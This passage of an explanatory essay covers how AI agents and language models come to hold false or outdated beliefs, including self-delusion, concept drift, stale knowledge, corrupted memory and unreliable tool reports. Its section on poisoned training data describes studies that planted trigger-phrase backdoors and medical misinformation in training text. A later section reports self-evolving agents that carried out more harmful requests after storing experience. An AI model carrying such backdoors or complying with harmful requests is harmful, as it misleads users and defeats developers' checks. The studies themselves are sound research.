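A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence from everything before it. An obvious way to turn one into an agent is to have it predict an expert's next action and then take that action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how such an agent can become certain of something it has never observed.

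The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The model predicts accurately when the expert chooses the box. If the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with probability 1, and it is right because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

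When the model now has to choose, it gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks at random. If it picks box 1, it adds "box 1" to its history and again predicts a prize with probability 1, because the chosen box held a prize in every recording. The true probability is one half, and the model would have been just as certain of a prize if it had picked box 2.

The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, and the model's choice didn't. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's own action as an intervention, using the same notation as for removing the sign. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the agent observes afterwards, the two ways of updating are

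$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The first line conditions on the action, which is correct when the expert chose it. The second line omits P(a | θ), the evidence from the choice itself. There is no o before the box is opened, so the second update leaves the probabilities at one half.

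In this example, opening the box settles the matter. In a longer task, the false evidence can outweigh the real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts at 20% for each machine, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that machine 3 is the best becomes

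$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 0.33 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 0.08$$

depending on whether it conditions (left) or intervenes (right). A loss should lower its confidence in the machine from 20% to 8%. A model that conditions on its own choice becomes more confident instead. After five losses in a row on machine 3, it would be 89% sure that it had found the best one.

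In one of the three simulated runs, the conditioning model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times and another machine was the best. It settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. The intervening model was playing the best machine almost every time by the end of all three. Three runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains the results. Unlike the baker who stays out of town, the conditioning model receives evidence against its belief and still becomes more certain.

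For a language model, the hidden fact may be something the writer of a text knew. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and announces cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a model that names Maxwell as an author and then treats its own sentence as evidence about who the author is. If the rest of the text makes the hidden fact plain, treating its own words as evidence barely changes what the model infers, and Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains.

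The correction is to train the agent with feedback from an expert who knows the hidden fact. The agent chooses an action, which goes into its history, and the expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The agent's penalty depends on how much probability it gave to the expert's action. Over many tasks, the agent learns that observations carry information about the hidden fact and its own past choices do not.

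This needs an expert who can respond to whatever the agent does, so fixed recordings aren't enough. If the agent opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording can't show what comes next. In another recording where the expert opened box 2, the prize may have been somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues left learning from fixed recordings as an open problem. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the error because it treats actions as choices made from outside the model, so they never count as evidence.

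### Shortcuts in current models

Larger models still rely on misleading patterns. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, using 124 such patterns from real-world pictures, and even the best models often relied on them. Extra training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models hadn't seen before but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

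Robots that take spoken or written commands can similarly learn to ignore them if the demonstrations lack variety, because the camera angle or the background may reveal the task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that the underlying vision-language models differ substantially in how prone they are to this. Its training method, which makes models less likely to use such visual cues, often eliminated the shortcut in simulation and on real robots.

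### Agents that can run experiments

An agent that learns from records can still learn about causes if it can experiment later. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely to imitate an expert who changed each of five variables in turn, then used the results to reach a goal. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training data but strongly influenced it in the tests, and the agent still earned close to the maximum reward. It had learned a procedure for finding causes, which required it to intervene during the test. In another environment, explanations in words let agents learn the right lesson even from data in which the possible causes always occurred together. Someone could similarly help the warehouse robot by explaining why the cleaners put out signs.

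Some recent language models do well on small causal puzzles. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and models four objects and a machine that some of the objects switch on, and let them test any combination. When either of two objects was enough, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 24 of 24 trials, and people did so in 48 of 51. When the machine needed both objects at once, GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials and people in 34 of 51. The weakest model, deepseek-chat, solved only 1 of 24 trials in this harder condition.

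*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents misleading evidence, whereas that puzzle has 32 possible explanations and gives a clean answer to every test. The agents design drones and see the damage only on those that return. In one scenario, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas survive because of the damage. Most surviving drones therefore have broken antennas, which makes a stronger antenna look like the obvious improvement. The best of 30 models reached 68% survival, compared with 78 to 85% for the best possible designs. Only 5 to 7% of sessions earned any credit for the causal reasoning in their written explanations, and a larger reasoning budget did not consistently help.

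*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) looks for where the reasoning fails. Seven language models investigated simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault. The models could raise, lower or block gene activity, then had to name the fault and propose a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 11. A repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis because changing one gene may compensate for a fault in another.

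Lack of evidence explains few of the failures. The available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms across all difficulty levels. When experiments could rule out a competing fault, the models ran at least one that did so in 91% of sessions. They diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of the sessions where they ran one. The models did little to seek out this evidence, since 24% of their experiments separated the true fault from a competing one, compared with 19% expected from random choice.

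Models that had both raised and lowered the faulty gene before answering were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had changed it in only one direction. Comparing the two results may have helped, or models that already suspected the right gene may just have tested it more thoroughly.

In a further experiment, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same experimental records and two candidate faults. When the researchers also supplied the result that each fault would produce in every experiment, the models chose correctly 88 to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out those results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74%. They could find the decisive result in the records, but often couldn't work out what results each fault would produce.

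## Beliefs that have gone out of date

The warehouse robot's belief that a dry floor gives a strong reflection 20% of the time was correct until the warehouse installed brighter lamps. Its belief that a warning sign makes the floor wet, by contrast, was always false, and someone could have shown the robot that mistake on the first day. The belief about reflections rested on good evidence, and rechecking that evidence would reveal no mistake, because the robot's error is applying it to a warehouse that has since changed.

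### How fast a belief goes stale

Suppose a fact has a 1% chance each day of changing for good. The chance that it still holds n days after the last check is 0.99ⁿ, and

$$0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$$

so a belief last checked 69 days ago is as likely false as true. An agent that needs to be 95% sure has to check every five days. One that needs to be 99% sure, as the robot does before it crosses the patch, has to check every day.

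Some facts can change back. If a door is either locked or unlocked and has a 1% chance each day of switching, a belief about it that starts out right has a 62% chance of being right after 69 days, and that chance never falls below 50%.

To do this arithmetic, an agent has to know when it last checked and how often the fact tends to change. A bare note that the door is locked contains neither. The rate is also hard to learn for things that rarely change. After 69 days without a change, the 3/n rule for events that have not happened yet excludes only rates above about 4% a day.

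### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation a learner has learned. Usage varies, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes as concept drift. In real drift, P(y | X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, changes. The new lamps caused real drift, since a reflection used to mean a 31% chance of water and now means a 10% chance. In virtual drift, only the distribution of inputs changes, as when a weather model trained in autumn starts to receive winter readings. The relation it learned still holds, but the model may have seen few examples like the new ones. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for real drift alone, including "concept shift" and "population drift".

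Drift can be sudden, as when the staff replace every lamp overnight. It is gradual when old and new conditions alternate for a while and the new ones become more common, as when the staff replace one lamp a week. Some researchers treat change through many small intermediate stages, such as the wear on the robot's tyres, as a separate, incremental form. Drift is recurring when earlier conditions return, as winter conditions do each year.

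Gradual drift is hard to recognise early because, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) points out, the first few cases from the new conditions look like random noise. With recurring drift, such as the change of seasons, a learner that discards last winter's data as obsolete will have to learn about winter again.

### Forgetting on purpose

A learner that weighs all its evidence equally can take a very long time to notice a change. Suppose a route works 1,000 times in a row, then a wall goes up and the next 100 trips fail. A learner that averages its whole history still estimates the chance of success at

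$$\frac{1000}{1100} \approx 91\%$$

The learner would need another 900 failures to bring the estimate down to 50%. If the wall had gone up after 100 successes, 100 failures would have been enough, so a learner with more experience is slower to correct itself.

One remedy is a sliding window, which keeps only the latest observations. With a window of 50, the estimate reaches 50% after 25 failures and zero after 50. Another is a forgetting factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks the weight of old evidence at every step. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, use one for an agent that keeps a count α of evidence for a claim and a count β of evidence against it. If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the counts change by

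$$\alpha_t = \gamma\,\alpha_{t-1} + y_t, \qquad \beta_t = \gamma\,\beta_{t-1} + (1 - y_t)$$

and the estimate is α/(α + β). Each step adds one observation and removes a fraction 1 − γ of the total, so the total settles at 1/(1 − γ). That makes the effective memory 1,000 observations for γ = 0.999 and 20 for γ = 0.95.

The table shows the results for different memories on the blocked route. The last column gives the typical error (one standard deviation) on another route, where nothing changes and 80% of trips succeed.

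| Learner | Effective memory | Estimate after 1,000 successes and 100 failures | Typical error on a steady 80% route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages everything | all of it | 91% | shrinks towards 0 |
| γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 86% | 0.9 points |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 2.8 points |
| γ = 0.95 | 20 | 0.6% | 6.4 points |

A learner that keeps only its most recent observations gets a noisy estimate, but keeping older ones can leave the estimate out of date. The best memory length depends on how often the world changes, which the learner may not know. A robot with a 99% safety threshold can hardly use a memory of twenty observations, since that is too few to distinguish a 1% hazard from a 3% one.

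Forgetting also keeps the learner from ever becoming certain, and Chong and colleagues use this to give an agent a reason to keep asking questions. But checking what it doubts is a poor way for an agent to find beliefs that are both confident and out of date. In one of their simulations, the share of evidence supporting a claim suddenly fell from 80% to 20%. Before the change, an agent that always checked whatever it was least sure about was more accurate than one that checked at random. Afterward it was temporarily less accurate, because it had built up more confidence in the old state.

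### Detecting a change

A learner can watch for signs of change and discard old data only when it finds them, instead of forgetting all the time. Suppose the robot normally succeeds on 90% of its trips along a route and raises an alarm after a fixed number of failures in a row. One day the success rate falls to 50%.

| Failures in a row that trigger the alarm | Average trips before a false alarm | Average trips to notice the fall to 50% |
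|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 14 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 30 |

Each extra failure the robot waits for makes false alarms about ten times rarer and roughly doubles the delay. Smaller changes take longer to notice. If the success rate falls only to 80%, the three-failure rule takes 155 trips on average to detect the change.

Practical detectors use more of the data but face the same trade-off. ADWIN, which Khan and Sadaoui describe, keeps a window of recent errors and, after every new one, compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If they differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, it signals drift. The window can grow while nothing changes, so the user doesn't have to choose its length. Another detector, EWMA, keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent errors, and raises an alarm when the average rises too far above its normal level. Increasing that weight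 speeds up detection but makes the detector more sensitive to noise.

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods on artificial and real data and found that none was best overall. Within one family, the detector that did best on abrupt artificial changes did worst on the real data. They scored each method by how well a classifier predicted after being retrained at each alarm, so the results don't show how long each detector took to detect a change.

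All these detectors need data on whether the predictions came true. A robot that always takes the detour makes no errors on the patch, so no error-based detector will show that the patch has become safe. Other methods use only the inputs, but they are more prone to false alarms.

### What a language model takes the date to be

A language model's training data end at its knowledge cut-off, and its weights then usually stay fixed while the world changes. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cut-off by testing which recent events a model knows about. It warns that a model can blend outdated facts into its reasoning if nobody takes the cut-off into account.

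A learner can also be wrong about the date. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, without an internet connection. When he told it the year, it accused him of trickery. Once it had access to current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

That is an anecdote, but van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues measured something similar in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They gave models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the model favoured a past-tense verb or a present or future one. The first year for which the model no longer favours the past tense is the present year implied by its choice of tense. Across 13 open models without chat training, that year was on average about ten months from the end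 of the training data.

The researchers then tried to change the year implied by the models' verb tenses by stating a different year in the prompt. When asked directly for the current year, the models gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but their verb tenses matched it in only 1.7%. So a model can repeat today's date correctly while other parts of its behaviour still reflect an earlier one. The experiment concerned grammar and doesn't show that the models made worse decisions.

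### Old and new facts in the same model

A model that gives an outdated answer may also have learned the newer one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases in which one person had succeeded another in a post, such as head of state or chief executive. They asked four open models of up to 8 billion parameters who held each post, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the old and new names. They then asked again with a date in the question.

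All four models preferred the old name in 53 to 54% of cases. Often they couldn't readily produce the new name even when given the date. Of the cases where they could, 4 to 10% were true conflicts, in which the model preferred the old name without a date and the new name with one. Putting a date before the original question recovered the new name in 61 to 81% of these conflicts.

Adding the date to a question takes little effort and often helps, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Hossain and colleagues also trained a detector to find conflicts from the model's internal activations, but it performed close to chance. So a user who wants to avoid such errors would have to date every question, not just the ones that need it.

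### When retrieved text disagrees with memory

Engineers often give a model current documents so that it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. When the two conflict, the model has to rely on one or the other. *ViAdminShift* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which language models accepted a coherent text that contradicted their stored knowledge, but often favoured that knowledge when given evidence for both sides. The documents can also be out of date, and old versions left in a collection make models less likely to use the current one.

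*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports tests in which altered text changed models' answers about fixed facts more readily than their answers about facts that change regularly. A sensible reader would be easier to persuade about the facts that change. A false document could overturn a model's true belief about something permanent, while a correct one could fail to update its belief about who holds an office.

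A single event can also make many beliefs out of date at once. *ViAdminShift* uses Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform to test whether a model that knows about the reform also changes its answers about individual wards. *STALE* (2026) does something similar for an agent's stored notes about its user. In its test cases, a later remark invalidates an earlier note without mentioning it.

### Agents that could check but don't

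An agent with a search engine can look up what has changed since its training cut-off. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether agents do so without being told to.

Researchers wrote pairs of questions about 2,829 deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, all later than the models' cut-offs. One question in each pair asks about the change directly, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare is alive. The other asks for something that depends on it, such as veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book. Hoare died in March 2026, so an agent that suggests him has relied on an outdated belief. The researchers kept the second question only if the model, with search switched off, recommended the person in all three attempts.

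Six models used their providers' own search tools at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 answered every direct question about a death correctly and avoided the dead person in 92% of the indirect requests. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.5% on the direct questions and 69% on the indirect requests. The median gap between direct and indirect scores was 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15 for departures from office. At low effort, the gaps were 40.5 and 18.7 points. The test includes only requests where old knowledge would mislead the model, so these figures don't show how often ordinary requests go wrong.

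Most of the failures happened because the models didn't search for the change. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, all run in a shared set-up that logged every search, at least 75% of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. Higher effort helped almost entirely by making the models search for the change. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely. But a rare change can matter just as much, so an agent deciding what to check should consider how much its answer depends on a fact as well as how often such facts change.

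Even a diligent agent can check only the assumptions it thinks of. In one example, a user asks where to go on safari after a drought has driven the animals away from a famous reserve. An agent that checks only whether the reserve is open will find that it is, and recommend it.

Information the agent gathered itself also goes out of date. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, such as a share price or a regulation. They varied the time before the user's last question and asked people whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. The researchers then compared the choices of 18 models with people's preferences in the 3,016 cases where people clearly favored one option.

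Without timestamps, the models could not tell how much time had passed and scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%, and most looked things up more often whether or not people thought it necessary. Reminding the models to consider the elapsed time had little effect, but worked examples helped some reasoning models. Extra training on such cases produced large gains in the smaller models that received it. All 18 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

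### Updating the model itself

Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer about a particular fact, without retraining it from scratch. A single edit often works, but problems arise when engineers make many edits in sequence, as they would have to do to keep a model current.

*ManiEdit* (2026) applied 500 edits to a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on three basic language tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Accuracy fell to nearly zero after 100 edits with two existing methods, and after 500 with a third. In a medical study, *Beyond Memorization* (2025), models edited with MEMIT scored zero on general knowledge and school arithmetic, and some of their output was random punctuation. AlphaEdit, a method designed for repeated edits, preserved most abilities after 100 edits.

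*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A layer's weights form a large matrix, which affects its input much more strongly along some directions than along others. The model's general abilities depend heavily on the strongest directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. The paper proposes a method that protects those directions, and reports that it largely preserved general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) also reports good results after 20,000 edits, in a test where most rival methods declined sharply after 5,000. In most of these studies, the researchers compared their own method with others, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

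Continual training, in which engineers keep training a model on new text, can update many related facts together. It risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, and may also miss some needed changes. When van Adrichem and colleagues trained eight models on data with shifted years, only one came to use verb tenses that implied the target year.

Phukan and colleagues expect engineers to combine training with checks for newer information. Training data can never be fully current, but a model trained on text about an upcoming election has a reason to check who won.

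### When the forecast changes the outcome

Beliefs can go out of date because the world changes on its own, but an agent can also make its beliefs obsolete by acting on them. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences the outcome it is about.

Suppose a controller forecasts the wait at a loading bay, and robots that see a long forecast go to another bay. If the forecast is f seconds, the actual wait is

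$$80 - 0.5f$$

The controller learned from data collected before anyone could see its forecasts, so it first predicts a wait of 80 seconds. Robots stay away and the wait drops to 40. The controller retrains and predicts 40, which attracts robots and raises the wait to 60. Further rounds give waits of 50 and then 55, and the forecasts settle at about 53, the only forecast that matches the wait it produces.

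If the robots respond three times as strongly, the wait is 80 − 1.5f. A forecast of 32 would then come true, but retraining never reaches that forecast unless it starts there. A forecast of 40 leads to a wait of 20, a forecast of 20 to a wait of 50, and a forecast of 50 to a wait of 5. A drift detector would correctly detect a change each time, and each retraining would cause the next change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

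A forecast that comes true can still mislead. Suppose a bank charges more interest when it expects more borrowers to default, and the higher payments cause some of the defaults. If the default rate is 4% plus half the forecast rate, a forecast of 8% comes true exactly. Had the bank forecast 2% and charged accordingly, only 5% would have defaulted. Unlike the baker who stays out of town and never tests her false belief, the bank tests its forecast every year and finds it accurate. Its mistake is to attribute the 8% to the borrowers alone, when it also depends on the interest rate the bank chose.

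## False reports, poisoned data and corrupted memory

The warehouse robot could ask a worker whether the patch by the door is dry instead of looking for itself. Most learners get many of their beliefs this way, from users, documents, tools, other agents or their own notes. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people do the same, because nobody has the time or ability to master every subject. But even a learner that reasons perfectly can be wrong if a source it relies on is mistaken or lying.

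Mazumder and Liu (2022), in *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, want chatbots to learn facts from their users. They argue that an assistant with many users would become very knowledgeable if it learned even a little from each one. But it could also pass one user's mistake on to all the others.

### Ten reports from one source

Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time about whether the patch is wet or dry. It is wet on 10% of mornings, so before anyone reports, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is dry. A worker is four times as likely to report "dry" on a dry morning as on a wet one, so one report of "dry" raises the odds to 36 to 1. That leaves a 2.7% chance that the patch is wet. The robot crosses only if that chance is below 1%, so it takes the detour.

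Now suppose ten workers report that the patch is dry. If each of them looked, the odds become

$$9 \times 4^{10} \approx 9.4 \text{ million to } 1$$

But if one worker looked and the other nine repeated what he told them, the odds should still be 36 to 1. A robot that counts the ten reports as independent will cross, expecting to gain almost 1, and will lose 1.7 on average. Even one copied report would mislead it, because counting two reports separately would lower its estimate of the chance of water to 0.7%.

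The robot may not know who copied whom, but it can allow for the possibility. Suppose it gives a 1% chance that all ten reports come from a single source. Ten matching reports then multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.8^{10}}{0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.99 \times 0.2^{10}} \approx 57$$

instead of by more than a million. With this small suspicion, the robot's confidence peaks at five matching reports and then falls. After a hundred it is back at 36 to 1, since a hundred people who are each wrong one time in five would almost never agree unless they were repeating someone.

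Separate documents can contain the same error if the same AI model wrote them. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9% of recent US news articles. An agent that finds a claim in five articles by the same model may be seeing the same mistake repeated.

### Poisoned training data

A source can also mislead a learner on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or misleading examples in the data a model will learn from. Researchers often assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, which would make models with more training data harder to poison.

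Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included planted documents, designed to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

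This is likely because ordinary text almost never contains the phrase, so extra clean text doesn't contradict what the planted documents teach. A false claim about a common subject is harder to plant because the training text also contains many true claims about that subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. When they replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation, their models made harmful medical statements more often. The models' scores on standard tests didn't fall, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

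Both groups poisoned models they had trained themselves, so neither study shows that anyone has harmed the public this way. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour that is easy to notice. The experiments on training from scratch do not show whether so few documents could teach something subtler, such as writing insecure code, or whether the effect would last through the further training developers do before releasing a model. An outsider would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. The work by Souly and colleagues does, however, undermine the idea that a huge training set protects a model by diluting bad data.

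### Whether a tool adds justification

AI agents often call tools, such as a search engine, a database or another language model, and the agent's software usually stores whatever they return as an observation. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that this practice treats weak claims as better supported than they are. In one of their examples, an agent asks an "expert" tool, itself a language model, for a diagnosis, and the tool returns pneumonia as a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65. The software stores this as an observation, and the agent then states it as a fact, although nobody has examined the patient in the meantime.

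A claim's warrant can be defined as the observations behind it and the rules of inference that lead from those observations to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule that has been independently shown to be correct. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly supported claim passes through an interface and is then treated as well supported, even though no step added warrant.

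Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that circular justification is inevitable in software that treats the agent's statements and tool results as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets text from language models influence how firmly the agent may assert something. One model can then make a claim, and a second model behind a tool can endorse it. The software records the endorsement as an observation and lets the agent assert the claim more firmly. They conclude that a better second model would not help, and that using one language model to judge another is unsound for the same reason. They propose labeling each tool by whether it observes the world, computes something from observations or generates claims, and never counting generated claims as observations.

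Reliabilists would reject part of this. They hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. Marchal and colleagues take a similar view of AI systems. They think a system's outputs can be justified without any understanding of truth, provided the system tracks truth reliably.

If a language model judges from photographs whether a floor is wet, and tests show that it is right about 95% of wet floors and 95% of dry ones, a verdict of "wet" should multiply the robot's odds that the floor is wet by 19. A moisture sensor with the same record would warrant the same update, because Bayes' rule depends on how often each tool is right, not on whether it is called a generator. The argument from circularity would also imply that one human witness can't corroborate another, since both produce statements, but human witnesses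 can corroborate each other.

Corroboration requires that the agent and the model checking it would not make the same mistakes. Suppose the second model repeats the agent's answer half the time and otherwise judges for itself with 80% accuracy. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by only 1.5, whereas an independent judge of the same accuracy would multiply them by 4. If the second model always repeats the agent, its agreement provides no evidence. Two copies of one language model may come close to this.

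Romanchuk and Bondar are right that passing a claim through an interface does not in itself make it more reliable, and that a log entry reading "tool result" omits what an auditor would need to know. Their rule that generated claims are always weak goes too far, since it would have an agent discount a well-tested model but trust a database that nobody has updated for years. A tool's answers are reliable evidence only if someone has checked them against the world in conditions like the ones where the agent now uses the tool, because tests on wet and dry floors give little evidence of how it will classify oil.

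### How an error survives in an agent's memory

Theories of ideal agents such as AIXI usually assume a perfect record of everything that has happened. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops this assumption because a real agent's memory is part of the world, which can alter it. An agent can also corrupt its own memory by writing down something false.

Suppose a leaking pipe keeps the patch wet all week. On Monday the robot misreads the camera image and writes a note that the patch is dry. On Tuesday it retrieves the note, crosses without checking the camera, doesn't skid, and writes another note that the patch is dry. It does the same for the next four days. Those five safe crossings are some evidence of a dry floor, but three wet crossings in four also end without a skid, so together they should multiply the odds by only

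$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.75}\right)^5 \approx 4$$

which is as much as one worker's report. A robot that treats each of the five new notes as a separate report would multiply the odds by 1,024. It makes the same mistake as with the ten workers, except that here it is copying itself.

*MemDoctor* (2026) inserted false values into the memory of an agent that works with text and images. This raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points, and the agent quoted the false record in 97% of its wrong answers. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the false values were still in memory. The failure rate rose by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 when another record or a saved image did. These figures come from one model and 20 scenes.

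An error can also return through the user, who may build the next question on an assistant's wrong answer. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated this route from memory, using 144 constructed conversations and two small open models. They wrote a correct and an incorrect version of the same answer, then varied which version went into the assistant's memory and which shaped the next question. The effect of an error generally faded as the conversation went on, but errors that entered through memory lasted longer. Some stopped appearing in the assistant's ordinary replies, but a direct question could still bring them out. Repairing the questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, repairing the memory 70.2%, and repairing both 98.3%.

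Agents also store their own past work and use it as examples for new tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), one agent answered questions about health records, one planned paths for a car, and one identified attacks on a network. Each did this over one to two thousand tasks. When a new task resembled a stored one, the agent tended to produce a similar output, whether or not the stored one was right. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right under different rules for what to store.

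| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that passes a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, though the difference was clear for only two of the agents tested. To see why, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples, but with the correct path in each one. The agent immediately did better. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the corrected and original runs widened as uncorrected errors accumulated.

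The third row also bears on the dispute about tools, because it suggests that one language model's approval of another's work carries some information. Filtering by that approval did better than storing everything for all three agents, though for the driving agent it was still worse than adding nothing. A poor judge can also do damage when it decides what to delete. Deleting records that a language model rated as unhelpful lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. With the strict check, the same deletion rule raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%, but that check requires correct answers, which an agent at work seldom has.

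### Rules that come back after deletion

Many agents also draw general rules from their past work. The robot might write "the patch is safe before noon" and drop the details of the mornings that led to the rule. If someone later deletes the rule, the robot may infer it again from the log, which still records crossings before noon without a skid. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

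Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep only the logs of what happened. The agent works out advice for each task from those logs and discards the advice afterwards. This worked better than storing the advice for later use in all four combinations of model and task they tested. On simulated household tasks, discarding the advice raised one model's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7%. The other model, which was already good at these tasks, improved only from 92.7% to 96.0%.

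This is good evidence that stored rules can hurt, but it doesn't show that old errors lead to new ones. To look for that, Wang and colleagues flagged each rule whose use was associated with a lower success rate. Rules that the agent drew from work done under a flagged rule were flagged more often in most settings, by up to 55 percentage points. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because they would make both the old rule and the new one look bad. The researchers say that their data can't establish a cause.

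In a separate test on 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without any rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The agent completed about one task fewer with incorrect rules than with none, so the main harm in this test was that it lacked the help correct rules would have given.

### Wrong lessons from true records

An agent's memory can mislead it even if every record is accurate. Self-evolving agents improve by collecting experience from their own work, while the language model inside them stays the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let such agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. In one set of web tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests before gathering this experience and 50% afterwards. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the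 figure rose from 17% to 23%. All seven models tested became less safe on all three benchmarks.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length, the GPT-4o agent carried out 38% of the harmful requests, close to its original rate, so the longer prompt was not the cause. They attribute the change to the content of the experience, which is almost entirely about how to get tasks done. None of the harmless tasks called for a refusal, so the records contained no example of one. Similarly, the robot that crossed only on mornings when the floor looked dry learned little about wet floors.

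Adding records of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse some legitimate tasks. The experiments measure what the agents did, and an agent can carry out a harmful request without believing anything false about it. The results still show that accurate records can lead an agent to take the wrong action if the records cover only one kind of case.

### Models that train on their own output

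A similar loop can run through training, since text that one model writes may end up in the training data of the next. Suppose a model has learned that floors are wet on 5% of mornings, and it generates 20 imaginary mornings to train its successor. The chance that none of them is wet is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

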